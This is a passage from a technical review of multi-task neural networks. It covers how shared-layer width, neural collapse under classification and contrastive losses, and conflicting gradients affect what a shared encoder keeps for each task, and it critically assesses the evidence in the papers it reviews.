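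If the third vector instead lies in the plane of the first two, for example 0.6 along the first direction and 0.8 along the second, M has only two eigenvalues above zero, so two features serve all three tasks without error. The width a linear network needs is the number of independent directions among the task vectors, which may be far smaller than the number of tasks.

In the perpendicular example, one task loses everything and the others lose nothing. Huang and colleagues describe a different outcome, a compromise in which no task gets good features. Such a compromise can arise when equally strong tasks partly overlap. If two tasks share a single feature and their vectors have length 1 and are 60° apart, the best direction lies halfway between the vectors, and each task loses a quarter of the variance it could have predicted.

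Wu and colleagues give the example of k perpendicular tasks of length 1, for which the total error is k − r, where r is the number of shared features. With ten tasks and five features, the total error is 5, but the loss doesn't determine how that error is divided among the tasks. Fitting five tasks perfectly and dropping the other five gives the same total as leaving all ten with an error of 0.5 each. Two training runs with different random starts could therefore harm different tasks.

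These losses do not come from poor training. For tasks with common inputs, Wu and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the linear problem is also a global one, so a different starting point would not lead to a better stable solution. They note that the proof does not extend to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For those networks, they show only that a shared layer is wide enough if it can hold all the hidden units of the single-task networks. A good solution then exists, but training may not find it.

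### Why a narrow layer can help

A wide shared layer keeps tasks from interfering with one another, but in the linear model it also stops them from helping one another. If the layer's width r is at least the number of tasks k, every task ends up with the vector it would have found alone, including any errors due to a small dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that tasks share what they learn only if the width is limited.

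When two tasks with nearly the same vector share a single feature and one task has far fewer examples, the larger dataset mostly determines the feature's direction, and the smaller task only has to learn one multiplier. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the smaller task's error for this case. Given enough data for the larger task, the bound depends on the angle between the two vectors, how unevenly the smaller task's inputs vary across directions, and the noise in its labels.

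Similar vectors do not guarantee that joint training helps. In one simulation, a target task was trained together with one of two source tasks. Both sources had the same vector, whose cosine similarity with the target's was 0.96. Joint training helped with the first source, whose inputs varied most in the same directions as the target's. The second source's inputs varied most in other directions, and training with it harmed the target until the source had many examples. With little data, the second source could determine the shared vector well only in directions that hardly mattered to the target.

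Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of width on six sentence-classification tasks. Four concern sentiment or opinion: two sets of film reviews (MR and SST), customer reviews (CR) and opinion polarity (MPQA). The other two involve deciding whether a sentence is subjective (SUBJ) and identifying a question's type (TREC). The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word. They varied its output size from 5 to 500. The best shared width was 100, while the best widths for the six separate networks added up to 1,205.

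| Task | Best width alone | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy in joint network of width 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 200 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| MR | 200 | 76.4 | 96.0 |
| CR | 5 | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| MPQA | 500 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| SUBJ | 200 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| TREC | 100 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 82.6% for the separate networks and 85.1% for the joint one, although the six joint accuracies in the table average 86.8%. Accuracy fell by 2 points on SUBJ and 7 on TREC in the joint network. These two tasks have the least to do with sentiment, which is consistent with the idea that the shared layer mainly learned what the other four had in common. TREC's best width when trained alone was also 100, so a layer of that size was large enough for TREC before other tasks shared it.

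It is less clear that the shared layer was too small. The six heads have perhaps a dozen outputs in total, so 100 features were plenty by the linear count. But an LSTM also has to use its features as memory while it reads, so it may need many more than the heads do. One way to test this is to check whether accuracy on TREC recovers at a shared width of 200 or 500, but the paper does not report each task's accuracy at those widths.

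The largest gains may come from overlap between the training and test data. Wu and colleagues describe SST as an extension of MR, and they split the data at random into training and test sets. Unless they removed the overlap, the joint network could have trained on SST copies of the same sentences on which they tested it for MR. That would explain the jump from 76.4% to 96.0% better than shared features would. On the other four tasks, joint training lowered the average accuracy by 0.8 points. They repeated the width comparison with two other types of network and again found that the best shared width was below the sum of the separate ones. However, they used only SST and MR, the pair most likely to give this result. The contrast between 100 and 1,205 is therefore weak evidence of how much width six unrelated tasks need.

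### More tasks can improve the shared features

If tasks depend on the same features, adding more tasks does not take up more of the layer's capacity and can improve its features. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a nonlinear network. In the paper's setting, each input has d numbers, but every label depends only on the signs of r hidden features, where r is much smaller than d and each feature is a fixed combination of the d numbers. The tasks are yes-or-no questions that combine those signs in different ways. The shared layer has to find the r relevant directions in the d-dimensional input space.

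Their training method updates each head by one gradient step, then updates the shared layer. After the first step, the loss is lower when two inputs with the same label on most tasks have similar features. Two inputs with the same r signs have the same label on every task. If they differ in even one sign, their labels agree on only half of the tasks on average, so agreements and disagreements cancel. The remaining gradient pushes the shared layer towards the r relevant directions. With enough examples per task, the error in the shared layer shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks.

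In a simulation with 32 inputs and three hidden features, Collins and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and divided them among more and more tasks. The shared layer came closer to the three correct directions as the number of tasks grew, even though each task had fewer examples.

A single task often cannot teach the network all the features, however much data it has. In one family of tasks in the paper, the label is whether the number of negative signs among a subset of the features is odd or even. With three features, a randomly chosen subset leaves out at least one of them seven times out of eight, and the task's labels then carry no information about the missing feature. An encoder trained on one such task would be worse for the other tasks than the jointly trained encoder. Joint training counteracts collapse here, but only because all tasks use the same few features and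 the layer has room for them. The proof also assumes that the tasks depend about equally on every feature.

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, worked out what happens when the tasks do not depend equally on every feature. They consider T tasks with n examples each, whose vectors all lie in a common space of k dimensions, and ask how accurately one can estimate that space. The answer depends on the matrix M from the linear theory, with equal weights and divided by T. If λ is its smallest eigenvalue above zero, the best achievable error is of the order of

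√(d/(λnT)) + √(d/(λ²n²T)),

up to a maximum of 1. They prove this rate for linear regression and yes-or-no classification, and nearly the same rate for regression with a nonlinear link. The eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the tasks as a group depend on the weakest direction. A direction that few tasks use has a small λ and limits the accuracy of the whole estimate, however well the others are represented.

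In their example, all tasks but one depend on the same direction, and the last task depends on a second direction. Then λ is 1/T, and as long as T is not much larger than n, the error stays near √(d/n). That is about what one could achieve from the last task's own n examples, so the other tasks contribute nothing to finding the rare direction. With 100 inputs, 100 tasks and 1,000 examples per task, the first term of the formula is about 0.32. If half of the tasks used the second direction, it would be about 0.045. (The formula leaves out constant factors, so only the ratio between the two numbers means much.)

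A rare task can thus perform poorly because it has too little data, even when the shared layer can represent its direction. Cai and colleagues assume a known k and an exactly shared space, and their estimators are statistical procedures, not networks trained by gradient descent. A layer with fewer than k features would hurt the rare task further, because its direction has the smallest eigenvalue and would be lost first.

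### A test borrowed from physics

Neither theory offers a way to tell whether a given nonlinear network is too small for its tasks. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind the linear theory) proposes a test taken from Bell's theorem. Physicists use the theorem to check whether measurements on separated particles could all have had predetermined results.

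The test needs four tasks in two pairs, a₁ and a₂, b₁ and b₂. For each example, the score A₁ is +1 if the network gets task a₁ right and −1 if it gets it wrong, and likewise for A₂, B₁ and B₂. Let Eᵢⱼ be the average of AᵢBⱼ, which is high when the network tends to get both tasks right or both wrong. The CHSH statistic, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂.

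If all four scores exist together for every example, S cannot exceed 2. For a single example, the sum is A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂). Since each score is +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore 2 or −2, and S, its average over all examples, lies between −2 and 2.

One network with four heads always meets this condition, whatever its size, so its S can never exceed 2. Wu, Zhao and colleagues point this out and instead train four networks of the same size, one for each combination of an a-task and a b-task, and take one E from each. The network that learns a₁ with b₁ may then differ from the one that learns a₁ with b₂, so S can exceed 2. If it does, the results for at least one task depended on which task it was trained with.

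Their toy networks take four bits as input. Tasks a₁ and b₁ copy the first and third bits. Task a₂ is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two bits, which is 1 if they differ, and b₂ is the XOR of the last two. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, shared by two heads. For every hidden-layer width from 1 to 20, they trained networks on each pair of tasks from 100 random starts.

| Hidden width | Accuracy on a₂, trained with b₁ | Accuracy on a₂, trained with b₂ | Mean S | Runs with near-zero loss |
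|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 2.31 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 95% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99% |

At widths of 7 and above, every run fitted its tasks and S was exactly 2. As the network grows, S returns from above 2 to 2, and the paper calls this change the Bell boundary.

The peak at width 3 agrees with a simple count of hidden units. One ReLU unit is enough to copy a bit, and two are enough for an XOR. Two copying tasks therefore need at most two units, a copying task and an XOR at most three, and two XORs at most four. By this count, width 3 was enough for three of the four pairs, which had correlations of 1.00, 0.91 and 0.93, but one unit short for the two XORs, which had a correlation of only 0.53. This matches Wu, Zhang and Ré's rule for ReLU networks that a layer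 is large enough if it can hold the single-task networks side by side. The count also explains why two XORs did badly at width 2, and so why one feature per task is not enough outside the linear case.

### Image and language networks

Wu, Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in convolutional networks. Each image showed two handwritten digits, and there were four tasks: detecting whether the left digit was a 0, detecting whether the right digit was a 1, naming the left digit, and naming the right digit. The team trained networks with one to seven convolutional layers and 1 to 96 channels. S reached 2.96 with four layers and 32 channels, and was back at 2.00 with 96 channels.

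The training accuracies behind that peak are more informative than S. The network named the right-hand digit with 99.3% accuracy when its other task was detecting a 0, but only 64.5% when it also had to name the left-hand digit. With 64 channels, the second accuracy rose to 98.1%, as one would expect if the smaller network had been too small for both naming tasks.

Accuracy also fell on the detection tasks. A network with the same four layers and 32 channels detected the left-hand 0 with 100% accuracy when trained on both detection tasks. When the second task was naming the right-hand digit instead, it detected the 0 with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 90% for always answering "no". A head that ignores the image has a log-loss of about 0.33 on detection and 2.30 on naming, so learning detection could reduce the loss much less than learning naming could. Similarly, in the linear example, the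 task that could reduce the loss least was the first to lose its direction.

The language experiments use LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The rank of this correction varies from 1 to 64. It controls how much the model can adapt its features, but not how many features it has, because the width of the feature vector stays fixed.

With BERT, an older language model, and four unlike tasks (sentiment, paraphrase, common-sense questions and mathematics problems), S was 2.12 at rank 1, 2.22 at rank 2 and about 2 from rank 16 onwards. With Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets, reading comprehension and logic, S exceeded 2 by much less. It was about 2.05 at ranks 2 and 4 and close to 2 from rank 8. The correlations behind the 2.05 figure suggest that accuracy on one of the mathematics datasets changed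 by only a few percentage points depending on the partner task. The four Qwen networks at rank 4 also differed in the lower limit on the learning rate, and an effect this small could partly come from that difference.

When all four tasks were paraphrase identification, in English, French, Japanese and Korean, S rose from 1.47 at rank 1 to 1.99 at rank 64 and never exceeded 2. Wu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar tasks improve together. If all four correlations equal some number c, then S is 2c, which is at most 2. The test therefore misses a network that serves every task equally badly, since S would tend to be below 2.

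### What an excess can mean

The bound of 2 assumes that the networks have enough capacity and that each task converges to the same function whatever its partner. Wu, Zhao and colleagues combine these assumptions into one condition. A value above 2 shows that at least one assumption failed, but not which one. A network with enough capacity could still learn a task differently with different partners, for instance because one partner's loss dominated early training.

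The toy network seems to be an example of this. Four hidden units are enough for any of its pairs, yet at width 4 only 53% of runs reached near-zero loss, and the mean S was slightly above 2. The other runs failed even though a solution existed, so some of the excess at that width came from training rather than from a lack of units. Extra width may help in such cases by making a good solution easier to find. The fall in S as networks grow is therefore consistent with a shortage of capacity but does not prove one.

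The language experiments have a further weakness. The four datasets contain different texts, so no text can be scored on two tasks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues paired examples at random, such as a film review with a mathematics problem. Whether the model gets one right is then independent of whether it gets the other right, so each correlation is just (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the accuracies on the two tasks. In this setting, a table of accuracies by partner would show everything S does, and more clearly.

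S was calculated on training examples in all four settings, so it measures how well the networks could fit their data, not how well the features work on new inputs. The language experiments used only three random starts each and covered many configurations, with no correction for the number of tests. The rise to 2.22 in BERT is large compared with its spread of 0.05 between runs, but more runs are needed to confirm the excess of 0.05 in Qwen. None of the experiments includes a single-task control. Comparing the same task when trained with two different partners partly makes up for this, since the network's size stays fixed, but it can't reveal harm that both partners cause equally.

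Wu, Zhao and colleagues also measured gradient conflict, in which two tasks' gradients on the shared parameters point in partly opposite directions. In the toy network, the average cosine between the gradients was lowest, about −0.81, at width 3, where S was highest. It generally moved towards zero as the network widened, but stayed negative even at widths where the network fitted both tasks perfectly. In convolutional networks trained on the two digit-naming tasks, conflict was least frequent when S was near 2. In Qwen, conflict generally became less frequent at higher ranks. In BERT's pairing of common-sense questions with mathematics, it tended to become more frequent, although the typical cosine moved closer to zero. Gradients can therefore conflict even when a network has enough room for both tasks, so counting conflicts is not a reliable way to tell whether a layer is too small.

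## How can one task's loss erase what another task needs?

A shared encoder can lose information even when it has ample capacity, because discarding information that one task does not use can lower that task's loss. This is clearest in classification, where the loss is low when all images of a class have nearly the same features. Such features contain little information about an object's angle or which member of the class it is. Training does not always go that far, and a second loss can prevent it, but only if its opposing effect on the encoder is strong enough.

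### Features that depend only on the class

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered that classifiers tend towards this state, which they named neural collapse, when training continues after they get every training image right. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) explain in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the features of each class shrink towards the class mean, while the means move until they are all equally far apart. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Alcala and Andreeva (2026) state in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that this arrangement is possible only if the number of classes is at most the number of features plus one. An encoder with 2,048 features has room for up to 2,049 classes.

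The usual measure of the shrinkage is

NC₁ = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. It compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, and it falls to zero as the network collapses. Researchers who study contrastive losses call the shrinkage class collapse, whatever the arrangement of the means.

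Complete class collapse removes information from the features, so even a nonlinear head cannot recover it. If the features Z depend only on the class Y, they contain no more information about the pose P than the class does, so H(P | Z) is at least H(P | Y). When every class appears from the same range of angles, the class reveals nothing about pose, and no head can do better than a constant answer. Similarly, if a category has ten equally common models and the features encode only the category, a head can identify the right model only one time in ten.

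A wide encoder does not prevent this kind of compression. In *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, Wang and Palmer (2023) trained a ResNet-50, the encoder used on ShapeNet, with the supervised contrastive loss. Most of the label information fit into 10 dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 100 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They interpret neural collapse as a solution that keeps the information about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the image. However, they measured what the features kept, so their results are not direct evidence of what was missing.

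### Learned first and unlearned later

The supervised contrastive loss pulls each class into a cluster. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) showed that minimising this loss always destroys the differences between training images of the same class, but not necessarily the differences between new images of that class.

In one analysis, a linear encoder receives inputs that contain a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of several irrelevant features such as the background, and noise. Every encoder that minimises the training loss gives all training examples of a class the same output. But when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, the encoder's weights can change in some directions without affecting that loss. Some of those directions overlap with the subclass feature, so a linear head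 can predict the subclass of new inputs almost perfectly from some of the encoders with the lowest possible loss.

The minimiser with the smallest weights, by contrast, does not respond to the subclass feature, and a linear head on its output does no better than chance at predicting the subclass. Whether class collapse extends to new inputs therefore depends on which minimiser training finds. Gradient descent is known to favour simple solutions, so Xue and colleagues conjecture that it finds a collapsed one.

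The proof covers only the first part of this process: gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average value is large enough. In a simulation, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45, but the two subclasses of each class later merged.

Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with only 20 broad labels, each covering five of the dataset's 100 classes. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, although accuracy on the broad labels never dropped. Accuracy on some of the finer classes reached about 80% before the decline. In their comparison of losses, the network trained with the supervised loss alone scored 26.11% on the finer classes. Guessing at random among the five classes under the correct broad label would score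 20%, so little of the finer information remained readable.

If pose behaves like these subclasses, a multi-task network could encode what both tasks need partway through training and later lose the pose information. A probe applied only at the end would miss this. Probing saved copies of the encoder from several epochs would show whether it never learned pose or learned it and then lost it.

### From shrinkage to information loss

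Real networks rarely collapse completely, so it matters what happens to information that training has shrunk but not removed. Take a single feature x that has to code a pose p. The pose loss pulls x towards p, and a class loss pulls it towards zero, because images of one class should have the same feature whatever their pose. Suppose training minimises

a·x² + b·(x − p)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = b·p/(a + b). With a = 9 and b = 1, x is p/10, so the pose signal shrinks to a tenth of its original size. A head can undo this by multiplying by ten. Pose now contributes little to the distances between images, but no information is lost.

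Suppose noise of a fixed size is added to x after the shrinkage. The shrinkage then cuts the signal-to-noise ratio in variance a hundredfold, because it reduces the signal's variance but not the noise's. If p has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.01, the ratio drops from 100 to 1, and the best linear head explains 50% of the variance in pose instead of 99%. Multiplying by ten no longer helps, because it enlarges the noise as well. If p and the noise areGaussian, the shrinkage reduces the feature's information about the pose from about 3.3 bits to half a bit.

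Shrinkage turns disordered geometry into information loss here only because the noise stays the same size as the features shrink. Randomly dropping features during training or rounding to low precision could add noise of this kind. Noise already in the image, such as blur, passes through the encoder and may shrink with the signal. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) measures the separation of two classes as the squared distance between their means, divided by the total variance around those means. Scaling all features by the same factor does not change this ratio.

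The shape of the class loss also matters. A squared penalty weakens as x approaches zero, so it never removes the signal entirely. If the penalty is a·|x| instead, its pull stays constant, and the solution for a positive p is

x = p − a/(2b) if p is greater than a/(2b), and x = 0 otherwise.

Negative values behave symmetrically. With a = 9 and b = 1, every pose between −4.5 and 4.5 gives x = 0, so the information disappears even without noise. Thresholds of this kind also appear in some more realistic models of training.

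### What survives in collapsed classifiers

Yang and colleagues found that the small differences left after collapse can still hold much information. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters by standard measures, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

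To test how much of the original labelling remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions, split each cluster in two without labels, and trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. The classifier sorted test images into the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, nearly matching a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 epochs. By the definitions used so far, this network had disordered geometry for the original classes but little or no information loss.

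The result from Yang and colleagues probably differs from the 26.11% of Xue and colleagues partly because of the choice of classes. When Yang and colleagues used the official broad labels of CIFAR-100, which group similar things, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though bicycles stayed apart from buses. When they grouped the finer classes at random, those classes separated much better. The architecture also mattered, since the fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. The two studies also used different losses.

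It isn't obvious which case pose resembles. A chair looks very different from the left and from the right, but the views in between change gradually, leaving no gap where clusters could separate. Neither experiment tested a continuous target like that.

### Why 2,048 features did not save the pose

On ShapeNet, when category and identity had contrastive losses, training on the plain sum of losses made pose unreadable. The encoder was probably wide enough, since Nash-MTL preserved all five targets in the same encoder. The form of the losses is a more likely cause, but this is inferred from the set-up and the scores, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

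The ShapeNet losses acted on distances between whole feature vectors, with no head in between that could ignore some directions. Suppose the encoder stored class and pose in perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the distance between two images would satisfy

d² = d_class² + d_pose².

For two views of the same chair, the first term is zero, so any difference in pose increases d and therefore the contrastive loss, whichever direction the encoder uses to store pose.

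This would also explain why pose disappeared and identity did not. The category loss pulls chair 3 and chair 5 together, but the identity loss pushes them apart. Two views of chair 3 have the same category and identity, so both class losses pull them together and only the angle losses push them apart. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* that all images tagged with both "bird" and "cat" collapsed to a single point, a scaled average of the points for "bird" and "cat". One collapsed vector can therefore carry several class labels, as seems to have happened with category and identity on ShapeNet.

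The loss weights pose a serious difficulty for this account. The contrastive losses had a weight of only 0.02, against 1 for each angle loss. With a = 0.02 and b = 1, the squared-penalty formula shrinks the pose signal by just 2%. For the account to hold, the class losses must have pulled much harder than their weights suggest. That is possible, because a loss's pull also depends on its gradient, but Huang and colleagues did not report gradient sizes. The account also does not explain why category and identity lost to the angles when all five targets had ranking losses.

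One could test the explanation by putting a small network between the encoder and each class loss, so that the loss no longer directly determines distances among the encoder's features. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 in roughly this way on 100 classes of ImageNet, applying the loss after a two-layer network. They then removed those two layers and tested the encoder on 11 other image datasets. With the supervised loss alone, the variance within classes at the output of the two layers was 0.014, out of a total of at most 1. Yet the encoder reached an average accuracy of 68.00%, about a point below the best setting they tried. This suggests that an encoder's features can remain useful even when the features a few layers later, where the loss is applied, are close to collapse.

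### Several heads and numerical targets

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that when each classification task has its own head, neural collapse occurs within every head, but the class means have no consistent arrangement across tasks. With n tasks of K classes each, the features had a rank of at most n(K − 1), compared with nK − 1 for a single head that covers all the classes. For ten tasks of ten classes, that is 90 instead of 99.

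The lower rank does not necessarily harm any task. Ten equally spaced points span nine dimensions, so 90 dimensions are enough for all ten heads. However, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained the tasks one after another on different classes of images, so their result does not show what happens when one image has labels for several tasks and one label's loss favours discarding information about another.

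Networks that predict numbers also collapse, but they keep more of their targets' structure. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found that these networks' features settle into about as many dimensions as there are targets, and that the covariance of the features matches that of the targets. This happened in the last layer and several layers before it, and it required weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A network that predicts three pose angles can therefore collapse and still represent the full range of each angle.

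Training does not protect information that no target requires. In the collapsed layers of a ResNet-34 trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, nearly all the variance lay along a single direction, which left little to represent anything else about the face. A regression loss can therefore discard information about category, just as a classification loss discards information about pose.

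Andriopoulos, Basnet and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Multivariate Regression*, worked out which parts of the targets survive. Their model lets the features take any values, with one penalty on large features and another on large head weights. Let c be the product of the two penalty strengths, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the targets along their principal directions. At the optimum, the total training error is

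min(λ₁, c) + min(λ₂, c) + …

The network keeps each direction whose variance exceeds c, with an error of c, and drops each direction whose variance is below c. The example with |x| has the same kind of threshold.

Joint training does not increase the total error in this model. Take two targets with variance 1 and correlation 0.95. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, have variances of 1.95 and 0.05. If c = 0.1, two separate networks have a total error of 0.2, while the joint network has an error of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The joint network does better on both targets, but it has discarded the difference between them, so a third task that depended on this difference would fail. Andriopoulos and colleagues proved that the joint network's total training error is never higher under equal penalties. Their experiments with three robot-control datasets and one driving dataset agreed with this result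 at every strength of weight decay. They compared errors on the training data, so their results don't show how the networks would compare on new inputs.

What the model loses can depend on the units of the targets. In the driving dataset, the two principal directions of speed and steering have variances of about 209 and 0.024. With c = 0.1, the model drops the second direction and keeps the first almost perfectly. If both directions were rescaled to a variance of 1, the model would keep the second with an error of a tenth of its variance, but the first direction's error, in the original units, would rise from 0.1 to about 20.9.

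### When a second loss protects information

A second loss protects information if losing that information would raise it, and if its pull is strong enough to matter. Lee and colleagues calculated how strong it must be when the second loss is self-supervised. That loss gives each image its own place by pulling together altered copies of the same image and pushing all other images away. With a weight of α on this loss and 1 − α on the supervised contrastive loss, and with many images per class, the optimal features avoid class collapse exactly when

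α > m / (m − 1 + exp(m/((m − 1)τ))).

Here m is the number of classes and τ is the temperature, a sharpness constant like the one in the ShapeNet losses. For ten classes, the weight α must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at 0.9. At the common temperature of 0.1, a tiny weight is enough. Below the threshold, the variance within classes is exactly zero at the optimum, so a second loss with too little weight does nothing to prevent this collapse.

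Lee and colleagues' derivation assumes that features can take any position on a sphere with enough dimensions, and it leaves out the encoder that has to produce them from images. The variances they measured in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still matched the predictions. Giving the self-supervised loss more weight did not always improve performance on other tasks. In the ImageNet experiment, average accuracy on the 11 other datasets rose from 68.00% at α = 0 to 69.06% at α = 0.5, then fell to 63.06% when only the self-supervised loss remained.

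Xue and colleagues saw a larger benefit on CIFAR-100. Giving a fifth of the weight to an unsupervised contrastive loss raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26.11% to 41.37%. The benefit was smaller when they added to each image a random bit unrelated to its content but useful for telling images apart.

| Loss, with random bit added | Accuracy on 100 finer classes (%) | Accuracy on 20 broad classes (%) |
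|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 28.13 | 61.10 |
| Unsupervised only | 34.11 | 52.32 |
| Both | 35.72 | 63.94 |

Their theory suggests that this happens because, in the linear model, the simplest minimiser of the unsupervised loss keeps only the features that vary most across the data, as many as the output has room for. It drops a subclass feature if too many others vary more, and an easy but useless feature can take its place. Width matters here too, as widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the finer classes from 11.67% to 38.51% with the unsupervised loss alone.

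A loss for the threatened target protects it more directly than a general-purpose safeguard does, and even a few examples can help. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' study of training on successive tasks, an old task's remaining signal lies in directions that the new tasks do not use, and weight decay gradually erases it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the signal halves about every 14,000 steps, according to their formula. Mixing a small share of old examples into training was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable in the features. Restoring the network's own predictions on those classes took far more old examples, so poor output on a rarely trained task can come from its head while the encoder still holds the information the task needs.

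## Do conflicting gradients cause the damage?

Conflicting gradients can slow training and raise one task's loss, but there is little direct evidence that they make a shared encoder lose information. When training on a weighted sum of task losses converges, the tasks' weighted gradients cancel, so strong conflict is normal even in networks whose features work well for every task. Researchers have also found that gradients often conflict without obvious harm, and that clear harm can occur even when they don't conflict.

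### The case for blaming conflict

Huang and colleagues attribute latent representation collapse to conflicting gradients. A task's gradient has one number for each shared parameter, which measures how fast the task's loss rises as that parameter increases. At each step, training subtracts a small multiple of the summed gradients from the parameters. If raising a parameter would lower task 1's loss but raise task 2's, their gradients partly cancel in the sum, and neither task gets the step that would lower its loss most.

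The usual measure of how far two gradients g₁ and g₂ agree is their cosine similarity,

cos φ = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative.

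A negative cosine does not mean that the next step will harm either task. For a small step, task 2's loss changes by about

−t(‖g₂‖² + g₁·g₂).

It rises only if the gradients conflict and g₁ is more than 1/|cos φ| times as long as g₂. At a cosine of −0.1, task 1's gradient would have to be over ten times as long as task 2's. (With unequal loss weights, what counts is the length after weighting.)

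Yu and colleagues accept that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own". They propose that serious harm requires two further conditions: the gradients must differ greatly in length, and the loss must have high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. They measure the similarity in length by

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²),

which is 1 for equal lengths and close to 0 for very unequal ones. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes a similar danger near a steep "valley" in the loss, where one task's gradient dominates the update.

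Suppose the gradients have lengths 10 and 1 and a cosine of −0.5, so Φ is about 0.2. With a step size of t = 0.01, and counting only the slopes, task 1's loss would fall by 0.95 and task 2's would rise by 0.04. Curvature adds ½t² × curvature × ‖g₁ + g₂‖² to each loss. If the curvature along the step is 200 for task 1 and 20 for task 2, task 1's loss falls by only 0.04 and task 2's rises by 0.13, so the total loss rises. A step a tenth as long would lower the total but still raise task 2's loss slightly.

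The three conditions therefore explain how training can stall at a given step size, but they explain less about which features the encoder will have after training. Yu and colleagues prove that under certain sufficient conditions, removing the conflict lowers the total loss more than the plain step does. But those conditions require a step so long that, to second order, the plain step would not lower the total loss.

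Yu and colleagues' evidence from a neural network comes from two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button from above. Curvature was positive and rising throughout the 100 training iterations they plotted. Until the network learned the second task, most of the conflicting gradients also met a joint condition on angle and length, cos φ ≤ −Φ. Conflicting gradients met this condition less often once a network trained without the conflicting components began to solve the task. That fits the explanation, but learning the task could also have caused the decline. Yu and colleagues tracked the robots' success and did not test what the features contained.

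### Gradients cancel where training settles

Training on a weighted sum of two losses can settle only where a small change to the shared parameters no longer alters the sum. At such a stationary point,

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0, and so g₁ = −(w₂/w₁)g₂.

The gradients are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1, unless both are zero. With more tasks, taking the inner product of the whole sum with gᵢ gives

wᵢ‖gᵢ‖² = −Σⱼ wⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ, summed over the other tasks j.

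The left side is positive unless gᵢ is zero, so every task with a nonzero gradient conflicts with at least one other task. If all M weighted gradients have the same length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(M − 1), or −0.25 for five tasks.

Real measurements rarely match this derivation exactly, because weight decay adds its own gradient, training often stops before it settles, and noise from small batches usually moves the cosine towards zero. But the derivation shows that conflict at the end of training means that changing the encoder to help one task would, at least initially, harm another. This trade-off can exist whether or not the encoder has lost information.

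Gradients can conflict without destroying information. In the squared-penalty example, a class loss shrinks a pose signal p to a tenth of its size. The two gradients are 1.8p and −1.8p where training settles, so they are exactly opposed, yet a head can still recover the pose. Wu, Zhao and colleagues also saw conflict persist in toy networks that fitted both tasks perfectly.

Conversely, the shared features can be damaged even when the gradients no longer conflict, as in a linear network with two shared features and three perpendicular tasks. At the optimum, the two stronger tasks fit perfectly, so their gradients are zero. The weakest task's head gives the features zero weight, so small changes to the shared layer don't affect its output, and its gradient is zero too. The features contain nothing about that task's target.

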